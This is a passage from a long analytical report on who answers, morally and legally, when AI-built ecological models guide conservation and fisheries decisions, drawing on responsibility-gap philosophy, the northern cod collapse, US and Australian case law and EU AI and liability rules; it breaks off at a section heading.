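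Matthias argues that error rates do not help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts work nearly perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. That may be right about blame for a single failure, but it is less convincing about a programme that visits hundreds of reefs, because managers choose such a programme for its overall results. In simulation, Stewart and colleagues' ranking found more than twice as many outbreaks as managers' updated model, and a manager who chose it could defend that choice to the people whose reef it missed.

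The lift also differs from most AI-built ecological models because it keeps learning while people ride in it. A starfish model can stay fixed once the agency accepts it, so staff have time to test it and can read it if it consists of equations. Matthias's argument is stronger where a system keeps changing in use or acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Reading the equations has limits, since several incompatible models can fit the same data, but staff can know about that uncertainty in advance and can be asked what they did about it.

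#### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and machines are not fit subjects for blame, then there was never anyone to blame and the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken. Tigard also treats responsibility as a flexible practice. For instance, people already hold one another accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of dogs, and can insist on better behaviour in future.

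The dilemma is more convincing about blame than about accountability. If divers lose their livelihood because of a forecast that nobody could have improved, they may be wrong to demand a culprit. They are still entitled to ask a public agency why it relied on the forecast, even if no individual is to blame, because the agency's power to decide came with a duty to explain its decisions.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that control and knowledge are not the main issue, but they think Tigard is too optimistic. Holding people responsible works partly because they are vulnerable to one another and can feel ashamed or lose a friend or a job. A machine has no such vulnerability, and the people behind it may be so far from those it harms that they are hardly vulnerable to them either. A developer on another continent may never meet a dive operator whose reef has died. Vallor and Vierkant call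 this a vulnerability gap. It gives the agency a practical reason to require someone from the developer to attend any inquiry.

### Four things that can fail separately

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail for its own reasons. The debate often treats them as a single thing that is either present or missing. The reef examples below are invented.

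| Gap | What is missing | How it could happen at the reef agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took care, but the forecast failed in conditions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The modeller cannot tell the signing officer why the model expects an outbreak |
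| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a public forum | The developer keeps the model secret, so the agency cannot answer parliament's questions |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The developer cares only about speed and never asks what a missed outbreak would cost |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Readable equations would help the modeller explain the forecast to the officer, but the developer would still not have to release them. The divers could receive compensation and still not learn what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the hope that a new technical tool or legal rule will fix everything.

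They trace the public accountability gap partly to a change in who exercises discretion. Officials who dealt directly with citizens once made many judgements themselves. As agencies automate, more of those judgements pass to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public rarely sees. A reef manager who chose sites from experience could describe that experience to a parliamentary committee. The analyst who set a model's cutoff may have had just as much influence, but the committee would probably not know which analyst to question.

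Some gaps in culpability may be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers kept the risk as low as technically feasible and limited the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but people dispute whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. Fisheries agencies already set standards for stock assessments through terms of reference and peer reviews, but they have much less experience deciding what counts as reasonable care when software wrote the assessment.

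### Blaming the nearest person

A gap in responsibility leaves nobody to answer for a harm, but blame can also land on someone who could have done little to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system and its makers.

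One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. They made mistakes, but the people who designed the panel had made those mistakes far more likely.

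The reef agency's signing officer is in a similar position. The officer's name is on the order, so an inquiry would probably start there. But if the written assessment left out the modeller's warning that the forecast was unreliable, the officer was relying on a faulty panel. Blaming the officer alone would be unfair, and it would also leave the faulty assessment in place for the next decision. (Whether a signature can be a real check depends on the officer's time, information and power to refuse.)

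An officer can also exaggerate this defence. Someone who ignored a clear warning is not a crumple zone just because an AI system was involved. To tell the two cases apart, an inquiry must establish what the officer saw before signing.

### Developers' power over the problem

A developer can shape a decision without being anywhere near it. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, examine a kind of AI that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They begin with a starfish-killing robot submarine on the Great Barrier Reef, which carried 200 lethal injections, but they think that less visible uses raise bigger questions. The developer of a reinforcement-learning system defines what the software can observe, what it can do and what counts as a reward. The software then looks for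 a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward in year t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In Chapman and colleagues' fishery example, the software observes the number of fish, chooses a quota and receives the catch as its reward. These definitions contain policy choices. If only the catch earns a reward, the software gets no reward for leaving fish for seabirds. If setting a quota is the only available action, the software cannot recommend closing the spawning grounds.

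The discount factor, γ, can matter just as much. If a stock grows by 5% a year, each tonne of fish left in the sea becomes 1.05 tonnes next year. With γ at 0.97, those fish are worth 0.97 × 1.05 = 1.02 tonnes today, so waiting is better. With γ at 0.9, they are worth only 0.945 tonnes, so the software will learn to catch them now. A minister could approve the resulting quota without knowing that a developer had chosen 0.9.

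Chapman and colleagues argue that this power comes with little accountability. If the stock collapsed, a company could say that the software had developed its policy through interaction with its environment, so nobody could have foreseen the harm. The company might also own the platform and have a financial interest in how the problem is framed. Elected officials would still make the final decision, but they would be choosing among options that someone else had defined.

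Human modellers have much of the same power. An economist who calculates a quota with older methods also chooses an objective and a discount rate. In the menhaden decision, the people who chose which predators to include in the model had already influenced the target. Chapman and colleagues concede that human-derived solutions could raise similar problems. They also describe reinforcement learning in environmental policy as mostly a proposal so far, so their paper shows how developers could escape accountability but does not document a case of it.

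The remaining difference is one of degree. A neural network's policy is harder to question than a short set of equations, and a private developer may be harder to summon than a government scientist. Rillig (2026), in *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change*, expects the distance between people and decisions to grow if AI agents begin to manage ecosystems themselves. An agent told to maximise a farm's profit might give little weight to pollinators, and the people who deployed it would be several steps removed from each decision. Rillig leaves open who should answer for such effects. It would be reasonable to start with whoever set the goal, whether they gave it to an AI agent or a team of economists.

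### The northern cod

AI played no part in the collapse of Canada's northern cod, a stock that lives off Newfoundland and Labrador. Foreign fleets had badly depleted it by 1977, when Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles. Government scientists expected a strong recovery. They advised on quotas meant to take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, but for much of the 1980s they overestimated how many fish there were.

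One reason was that the assessments relied partly on catch rates from offshore trawlers. Cod gather in dense groups, and skippers with modern equipment could keep finding those groups as the total fell, so catch rates stayed high. An overestimate like this can make a seemingly cautious quota dangerous. If scientists believe there are 1 million tonnes of cod but there are really 500,000, a quota of 200,000 tonnes takes 40% of the cod rather than 20%.

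Inshore fishers, who worked from small boats near the coast, had noticed their catches falling. In 1986 their association published a critique in which university biologists argued that the official estimates were too high. The government did not change course. In 1989 its own scientists sharply reduced their estimate, and keeping to the target would have meant a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, worried about the effect on coastal communities, set the quota at 235,000 tonnes.

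The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. The day before the announcement, the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, told an angry crowd, "I didn't take the fish from the goddamn water." This was true as a statement about causation. But the crowd was asking how the government had used its power over quotas, and as minister Crosbie had to answer for that, even though earlier ministers had made most of the decisions.

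Scientists still disagree about how much cold water and a shortage of prey added to the effects of fishing, but the record allows a rough division of responsibility. Scientists were accountable for relying on trawler catch rates, and their managers for how they treated the 1986 critique. The early overestimates may have been honest mistakes in a difficult science, but the error became easier to foresee once outsiders had pointed it out. The minister already had the lower figure when choosing to add the extra 110,000 tonnes to the 1989 quota. Better software would not have removed that choice, and the minister could not have blamed an AI-built assessment for it.

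The case also suggests that learning machines did not create the responsibility gap. Accountability was difficult without them because many people shared responsibility for the decisions, oversight bodies were weak, and the model was unreliable. The inshore fishers had relevant knowledge and a great deal to lose, but they could not make the department justify its estimates before the stock collapsed.

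### Who answers for the reef

Suppose the invented reef agency's model forecasts an outbreak on one reef, and the signing officer sends the vessel there. The divers find almost no starfish, while an outbreak on a neighbouring reef kills much of the coral. An inquiry finds that the AI system had added a term linking starfish numbers to water temperature, which improved the fit to past surveys but gave badly wrong results in an unusually warm summer.

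Although the developer could not have known how that summer would affect these reefs, it could have learned from tests on other ecosystems how often the system adds terms that fail in new conditions. It could also have changed the search to remove terms that contribute little. The developer must answer to the agency for how the system works and for any claims made when selling it. If the contract gives the agency no right to ask about these matters, the agency's managers must explain why they signed it.

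The survey teams knew which reefs they had not visited and where poor visibility had made their counts doubtful. The bodies that supplied temperature records knew about gaps and faulty instruments. Both groups could correct or flag their data but had no control over the model. They are accountable to the agency for the quality of the data and for reporting its weaknesses, but not for a modeller who ignored weaknesses they had clearly reported.

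The agency modeller was in the best position to find the problem. The AI added the temperature term, but the modeller chose to keep it. The modeller could have read the equations, refitted the model without the term and compared the forecasts, or tested the model on earlier warm years. The modeller must therefore answer to superiors, the scientific panel and professional peers for accepting the term, even without being able to say why the AI added it. If a manager allowed two days for work that needed two weeks, the manager must answer for the deadline, and the modeller must answer for any failure to warn that it was too short.

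The scientific panel could know only what the agency showed it and what the panel itself requested. It could have requested a test on warm years or advised against using the model until someone had run one. Its members answer to the agency and to other scientists for the quality of their review. They did not send the vessel, so they do not have to justify the choice of reef unless they recommended it.

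The signing officer could not reasonably have been expected to find a faulty term in the code, but could have asked whether the model had worked in warm years, whether recent surveys agreed with it, and what would happen to the neighbouring reef in the meantime. The officer also had the power to delay the trip or send the vessel elsewhere. The officer is therefore answerable to the head of the agency, and perhaps to a court, for relying on the forecast given the information available. If the assessment left out a warning, whoever wrote the assessment is answerable for the omission.

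The minister probably knew nothing about the model's equations, but controlled budgets and policy and could have paid for more surveys or required independent testing before the agency adopted AI-built models. The minister must answer to parliament for the agency, including mistakes by staff the minister has never met. Dive operators and others who lost income should also be able to question the minister, through their representatives or at a public hearing.

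The AI system is not on this list because it cannot justify its conduct to a forum or face consequences. An inquiry can examine its code and outputs as evidence. Investigators could also ask the system why it added the term, but they would need to check the answer against the records, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how the term got there.

Several of these people may have to answer for the same lost coral, and an admission by one does not excuse the rest. They may also all have done their jobs well. If the modeller tested the term on every warm year in the records, the panel checked the work, and the officer weighed the remaining risk, nobody would deserve blame. The minister would still have to tell parliament why the agency had relied on the model and what the agency would change before the next season.

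## What the law asks of officials who rely on models

When a vessel goes to the wrong reef, the people harmed could ask a court to overturn the decision, or they could ask for someone to pay damages or be punished. These are separate legal questions with different tests. A judge can overturn a catch limit because the agency explained it badly, even if everyone took care and nobody owes damages. A careless decision can lead to a damages claim years after the deadline for overturning it has passed.

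### How US courts review a model

In the United States, people usually challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets a court set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge decides whether the agency properly considered the issues it had to address, and need not agree with the result, as Waters (2026) explains in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required a "rational connection" between the facts an agency found and the choice it made.

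The agency must also have given its reasons when it made the decision. Under a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court will not uphold a decision on grounds that the agency's lawyers thought of later. If the reef agency were American and its modeller worked out only after someone sued why the AI system had added the temperature term, the explanation would probably come too late.

Judges accept that every model simplifies. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a model's imperfections alone are not a reason to reject a decision based on it. But the court required a rational relationship between a model and the known behaviour of whatever it represents, and the Environmental Protection Agency lost because it had not shown one. The agency had classified an industrial chemical as high-risk using a general model of how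 gases spread, although the chemical is not a gas at ordinary temperatures, and had not justified doing so.

In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2013), an appeals court applied similar reasoning to wildlife. The fisheries agency had concluded that three pesticides threatened the survival of Pacific salmon. Part of its analysis assumed that young salmon would be exposed to lethal concentrations for 96 hours straight. The court overturned the conclusion partly because the agency had not explained why it expected that exposure in a real river, and the court did not need to find the assumption false to do so.

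An AI-built model can contain many assumptions of this kind, and agency staff may have missed some of them. A judge would want to know why the agency relied on a particular term, though the modeller would not have to explain how a language model came up with it, any more than a scientist has to explain where a hypothesis came from. Improved fit is a weak reason for relying on a term, because a term can fit by luck. Passing a test on earlier warm years would be a much better reason.

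### "Best available" science

Two US laws also set standards for the evidence agencies use. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to use the "best scientific and commercial data available" when they check whether a project would threaten a protected species. The Magnuson–Stevens Act, which governs federal fisheries, requires catch limits and other measures to be based on the "best scientific information available".

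The word "available" is important in both. In *Building Industry Association v. Norton*, a 2001 case about protected shrimp, the appeals court in Washington held that an agency must use the best data available, not the best data possible. An agency can therefore act on a rough stock assessment if it has nothing better, but it can't ignore better evidence that it already has.

This duty applies both to adopting an AI-built model and to rejecting one. An agency that adopted an untested AI-built model when its own scientists had a well-tested alternative would struggle to call the new model the best available. If an AI-built forecast had clearly beaten the existing model in a fair test, as Stewart and colleagues' forecast did in simulation, the agency would need a good reason to keep using the old one, and a policy of not using AI would probably not be enough.

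The duty also limits how cautious a forecast can be. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the agency had studied how often lobster gear entangles North Atlantic right whales, of which only a few hundred remain. Where the data were uncertain, it chose pessimistic assumptions to protect the whales. The appeals court held that the Endangered Species Act requires the agency to determine what is likely to happen, so it could not base its analysis on worst cases.

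The ruling would matter for a model like the starfish forecast, whose makers gave outbreaks extra weight in training. An agency that presented the resulting score to a US court as the likelihood of an outbreak could face the same objection the lobstermen raised. The agency would be safer estimating the likelihood as accurately as possible, then explaining separately why a small chance of a serious loss justifies action, if the statute allows that.

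A committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) describes a bill that would add a definition of "best scientific and commercial data available" to the Endangered Species Act.

### How far judges defer

Judges are most cautious about overruling agencies on scientific predictions. The Supreme Court established this in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste. In *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states applied it to habitat models. The US Forest Service had approved logging in Idaho after using the amount of suitable habitat to estimate the effect on a small owl. Opponents wanted the agency to check its method in the field, as an earlier ruling had required. The court abandoned that requirement and held that judges should not act as a panel of scientists that tells an agency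 how to test its hypotheses.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went further for cases under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but does not dictate their decision. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court ruled that the board should also have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling and held that the board did not have to study those separate projects, and that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an environmental review.

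Between the ruling and March 2026, lower courts cancelled only three agency actions in NEPA cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). Two successful challenges concerned logging projects in grizzly bear habitat. The Forest Service had concluded that the projects would not significantly affect the bears without working out exactly where dozens of miles of road would go. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that a challenge can still succeed when an agency leaves out something demonstrably relevant, but that attacks on its methods have become harder to win.

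As a result, opponents have a reasonable case if they can show that an agency had no road map to put into its habitat model, but a much weaker one if they object to the model's equations, even if they are right. Melissa Hornbein, an environmental lawyer quoted in the same report, thinks judges defer partly because they are unable or unwilling to examine technical arguments. That problem would be worse with a machine-written model that even specialists find hard to read.

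Courts defer to agencies because agencies have expertise. Opponents of a decision could argue that this usual reason for deference is missing if an agency's staff cannot say what a model assumes or when it fails. The argument seems right in principle, but an agency could answer it by showing that its scientists had tested the model thoroughly, even if they had not written it.

The Supreme Court also limited deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what "best scientific information available" means, but they still tend to defer to the agency on whether a particular stock assessment meets that standard.

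### The legal risk of using AI

Former federal officials have warned that courts could overturn government actions prepared with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report. The concern is that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their tone. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a similar concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

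Using AI to sort public comments carries a different legal risk from using it to model a fish stock. If an AI tool wrongly files a biologist's objection under "supports", officials may never answer it, and failure to answer a significant comment is a classic ground for overturning a rule. People can examine an AI-built ecological model even if they cannot examine the process that made it. They can read AIME's equations, run them on new data and remove terms to see the effect. Being unable to examine the process is a bigger problem with a neural network that recommends a quota directly, because the agency may have no reason to give beyond the network's output.

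No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agency may base an environmental decision on an AI-built model, but a Dutch case about conventional software raised a similar issue. Dutch officials granted permits using AERIUS, a program that calculated how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected habitats. In 2017 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the government had to publish the program's choices, data and assumptions fully and in good time, without waiting for a request. Otherwise, people contesting a permit could not see how the program had reached its results. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI-built model without any new law.

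### The new limits on US lawsuits

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act changes many energy and environmental laws. For people who doubt a model, the most important changes are to lawsuits under NEPA.

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) lists the law's main limits on lawsuits over environmental reviews. Opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from up to six years. For projects whose comment period falls after the signing, they can sue only if they raised the issue during that period. If they win, the court can send the review back to the agency for correction, but it cannot cancel the approval or stop construction because of the NEPA violation. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over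 energy projects* (2026) points out that the law restricts judicial review without ending it. House Democratic leaders had objected that the bill "eliminates judicial review", according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

The restrictions could still block a lawsuit when the problem is hidden in a model. Suppose an agency approves a mine using an AI-built habitat model, and eight months later a university researcher finds that one of the model's terms fails in dry years. By then, the 150-day deadline for suing has passed. Even before the deadline, a local group that had commented on noise and traffic could not have sued over a faulty term it knew nothing about.

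Bookbinder (2026), a lawyer and critic of the bill, considers the deadline a fairly minor problem because people who follow a review closely usually decide quickly whether to sue. Bookbinder objects much more to the comment rule. Until now, one group could usually sue over a problem that another group had raised, since the agency had already had a chance to respond. Under the new rule, a flaw in a model can be challenged in court only if someone who raised it is also willing and able to sue.

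The limit on remedies matters most when the harm is irreversible. A court might find a habitat model indefensible and order a new analysis, but the company could clear the forest while the agency reran the model. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, adds that another part of the act prevents agencies from changing most permits after issuing them. On this reading, a corrected model could show serious harm and the permit would remain in force. Sankar works for Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the bill.

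Lawyers at Arnold & Porter read the act less severely in a memo commissioned and published by C2ES Action (2026), a group that supported the bill. They point to an exemption for actions that an agency takes under other applicable laws. They conclude that, with some exceptions, the act does not significantly change what courts can order under the substantive laws that govern permits. The memo does not cover the act's changes to the Endangered Species Act, which include shorter deadlines for assessing harm to protected species. No court has interpreted any of these provisions yet.

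If the memo is right, opponents of a faulty model will have a strong reason not to rely on NEPA alone. They could argue that the agency also broke another law that sets its own standard, such as a duty to use the best available data. Bookbinder warns that even then it would be harder to stop a project while the case continued. The October version of the bill required opponents to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, where a likelihood had been enough before.

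Fishery cases already had a shorter deadline. Under the Magnuson–Stevens Act, anyone challenging a new fishing rule must file within 30 days of its publication. That is very little time to test an assessment model with thousands of parameters, unless the agency has released the code and data beforehand.

### When nobody made the decision

All of this assumes that there is a decision to challenge. Software can put that in doubt, as it did in the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

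Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described it as including interest. Pintarich paid it on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest, because the letter was a mistake and nobody had decided to waive it.

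The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had reached the conclusion it contained. The tax office had therefore not decided to waive the interest and was not bound to do so.

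Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since computers now do some or all of the work without human mental input. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if officials could send someone a letter that looked exactly like a decision and later deny having made one.

The dissent is more persuasive on fairness, because Pintarich could not have known what had happened inside the tax office. But the majority's view is the law unless a statute provides otherwise, as some Australian statutes do. The Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

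Under *Pintarich*, an Australian reef agency might not have made a decision to send a vessel if its software ranked the reefs and automatically emailed the dispatch order without an officer considering the matter. A dive operator could then have no decision to contest, and the agency could disown the order even if an operator had cancelled bookings because of it. An officer could remove the problem in a few minutes by reading the forecast and concluding that the vessel should go. *Pintarich* does not settle whether such a brief review would be a real check.

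### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

The second legal question is whether anyone must pay or go to prison. No court has had to answer it for an AI-built ecological model, but court cases from two disasters show how judges have treated people who gave or used forecasts made without AI.

In early 2009 hundreds of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, and a local technician was alarming residents with unofficial predictions of a large one. On March 31, six scientists and engineers met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department. Before the meeting, De Bernardinis told a television reporter that the small tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely. On April 6 an earthquake of magnitude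 6.3 killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged all seven with manslaughter. They argued that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and reassured the public, not that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. Relatives testified that their families had traditionally left the house after a strong tremor, but that this time some had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a judge accepted the prosecutors' argument and sentenced each defendant to six years in prison.

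In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It judged their statements against the seismology of the time and found no fault that would support a conviction. It also did not hold them responsible for what De Bernardinis had told the reporter, since they had not said it themselves. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

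### The Wivenhoe Dam claim

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane, Australia, and holds back floods. During very heavy rain in January 2011, its engineers had to decide how much water to release. Releasing too much too soon would flood roads and low-lying homes, but if they waited, the dam might fill and force a much larger release. They based their plans mainly on rain that had already fallen because they considered rainfall forecasts unreliable. The rain continued, the engineers had to release a great deal of water at the peak, and thousands of properties in Brisbane and Ipswich flooded.

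More than 6,000 people and businesses joined a class action. They argued mainly that the dam's operating manual required the engineers to take account of forecast rainfall, and that earlier releases would have made the flood smaller. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales agreed. It found the engineers negligent and divided liability among their employers: 50% to Seqwater, which ran the dam, 30% to SunWater, another state-owned water company, and 20% to the State of Queensland.

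Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had relied too heavily on the manual. Departing from a manual does not in itself prove negligence. The claimants had to show that the engineers fell below the standard of competent professionals in their position, and the court found that they had not shown this. The other two defendants, SunWater and the state, had already agreed to pay A$440 million to settle their part of the claim.

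### What a signing officer risks

Neither court imposed liability just because a forecast was wrong, which should reassure the reef agency's signing officer. In L'Aquila, the only conviction upheld concerned a public reassurance that the science did not support. An officer could make a similar mistake by telling dive operators that a reef is safe because its score is low. Stewart and colleagues' forecast misses too many outbreaks for a low score to justify that assurance.

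The Wivenhoe claim shows that ignoring a forecast can also lead to a lawsuit. The engineers distrusted the rainfall forecasts and said so, and their employers still spent years defending that judgement. An officer who sets aside an AI-built forecast should therefore record the reason as carefully as one who follows it. If the agency has a manual, the officer should also note any departure from it. The appeal decision helps officers who depart from a manual for good professional reasons, but not officers who depart from it because they never read it.

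The appeal court's test would be harder to apply to an AI-built model. Other engineers could testify about what a competent dam engineer would have done, but few people could yet say what a competent officer would do with an ecological model that a language model recently wrote. Until more people can, courts would probably borrow standards from related fields, such as stock assessment.

Neither case supports broad conclusions. The L'Aquila trial applied Italian criminal law, so it does not bind Australian or American courts. People had died, and relatives could describe how the reassurance had affected particular choices. In the Wivenhoe case, owners had lost property, and simulations could estimate how much lower the water would have been if the engineers had acted differently. Nobody owns a wild reef in the same way. A dive operator who sued would need to show how much coral an earlier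 visit would have saved and how much income the lost coral had cost the business, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for lost income alone.

The flood claimants also sued organisations, not the engineers personally. US federal law leads to a similar result, because the government normally takes the employee's place when someone sues a federal employee for carelessness at work. The government is not liable for choices that involve policy judgement, such as which reef to protect with a limited budget. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this defence fails when a rule prescribes a specific course of action and the employee does something else. An agency that requires three validation tests before anyone uses a model therefore loses some legal protection if its staff run only two. That could discourage agencies from writing firm rules, even though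 such rules would probably lead to better models.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the act's third annex. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections, but has no heading for conservation, fisheries or environmental management. A model that forecasts starfish outbreaks or recommends a catch limit is therefore not high-risk, even if a fishing town's livelihood depends on the result.

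Some environmental uses could fall under other headings. AI that serves as a safety component in water supply is high-risk, and the act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. AI is also high-risk if it helps the police assess how likely a particular person is to commit a crime, which could include poaching or illegal fishing. A map of likely poaching sites would probably not count, because it assesses places rather than individuals.

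The gap exists because the list focuses on threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, although the act names environmental protection among its general aims. The European Commission can add new uses on its own only under the existing headings. Adding a heading for environmental management would require new legislation from the European Parliament and the member states. The act does define serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident", which the provider of a high-risk system must report. A provider might therefore have to report that a water-supply system had poisoned a river, but the developer of a fishery model would have no such duty if its model helped to destroy a fish stock.

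For systems that are high-risk, Article 14 sets out what human oversight requires. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong
- interpret its output correctly
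- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a signature on a form would not be enough.

These duties were to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after 2027, the act would not require a European reef agency to apply Article 14 to a starfish model. The agency could still adopt the article voluntarily before then, and the article would be a reasonable basis for a contract with a developer.

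### Harm to people and harm to nature

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help a claimant whose case involved a model with thousands of parameters.

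A seaside town might buy an AI-built model that forecasts jellyfish swarms. If a defect makes the model miss a dangerous swarm, the town keeps the beach open, and a swimmer needs hospital treatment, the swimmer could have a claim against the developer. The developer could dispute the claim, because the directive covers software but does not treat information as a product. A developer that only emailed the town a weekly forecast might say that it had supplied information.

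If a similar defect led a reef agency to the wrong place and the coral died, the directive would provide no compensation for the coral. It compensates individual people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and the death of a reef that no individual owns is none of these. The dive company could not claim either, because the directive does not protect companies or compensate for lost income alone. Even a self-employed diver could not claim for a boat used only for work. A separate proposal on AI liability might have made some other claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

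The 2004 Environmental Liability Directive covers serious damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. A public authority requires the operator whose activity caused the damage to prevent more of it, restore what it can and pay the costs, but nobody receives compensation. If the habitat can't fully recover, the operator may have to improve another site and make up for what was lost in the meantime. Residents and environmental groups can ask the authority to act and can go to court if it refuses.

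For a listed set of dangerous activities, such as running a large chemical plant, the operator is liable even if it took every care. For other activities, it is liable only for harm to protected species and habitats, and only if it was at fault or negligent. The directive also excludes some harm that an authority expressly approved under nature-protection law. If officials approved a project because a faulty AI-built model predicted that it would not hurt a protected bird, the developer might not have to repair the damage.

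Public bodies can be operators too. In northern Germany, a public drainage association ran a pumping station that kept farmland dry, and an environmental group blamed the pumping for harming a protected population of black terns. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Naturschutzbund Deutschland v Kreis Nordfriesland*, that the directive can apply to work that the law requires a public body to do in the public interest.

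If a drainage body like this used an AI-built model of water levels to set its pumps and dried out the terns' breeding ground, it could have to restore the site. Unless its pumping was on the list of dangerous activities, the authority would first have to show that the body had been at fault or negligent. That would depend partly on how the body had tested the model before using it to set the pumps. The company that supplied the model would probably not be the operator, because it did not run or control the pumps, but the drainage body could try to recover its costs from the company if their contract allowed it.

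## What officials, the public and affected communities need to be told

People use "transparency" to mean four different things: disclosing that a model is in use, keeping records of how it was tested, making its reasoning understandable, and letting outsiders test it. An agency can do any one of these without the others, and the people who question its decisions do not all need the same one. A court can judge how carefully a drainage body tested its model only if the body kept records of the tests. Nearby farmers might be satisfied with much less, perhaps a notice that an AI-built model now sets the pumps.

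### Four things called transparency

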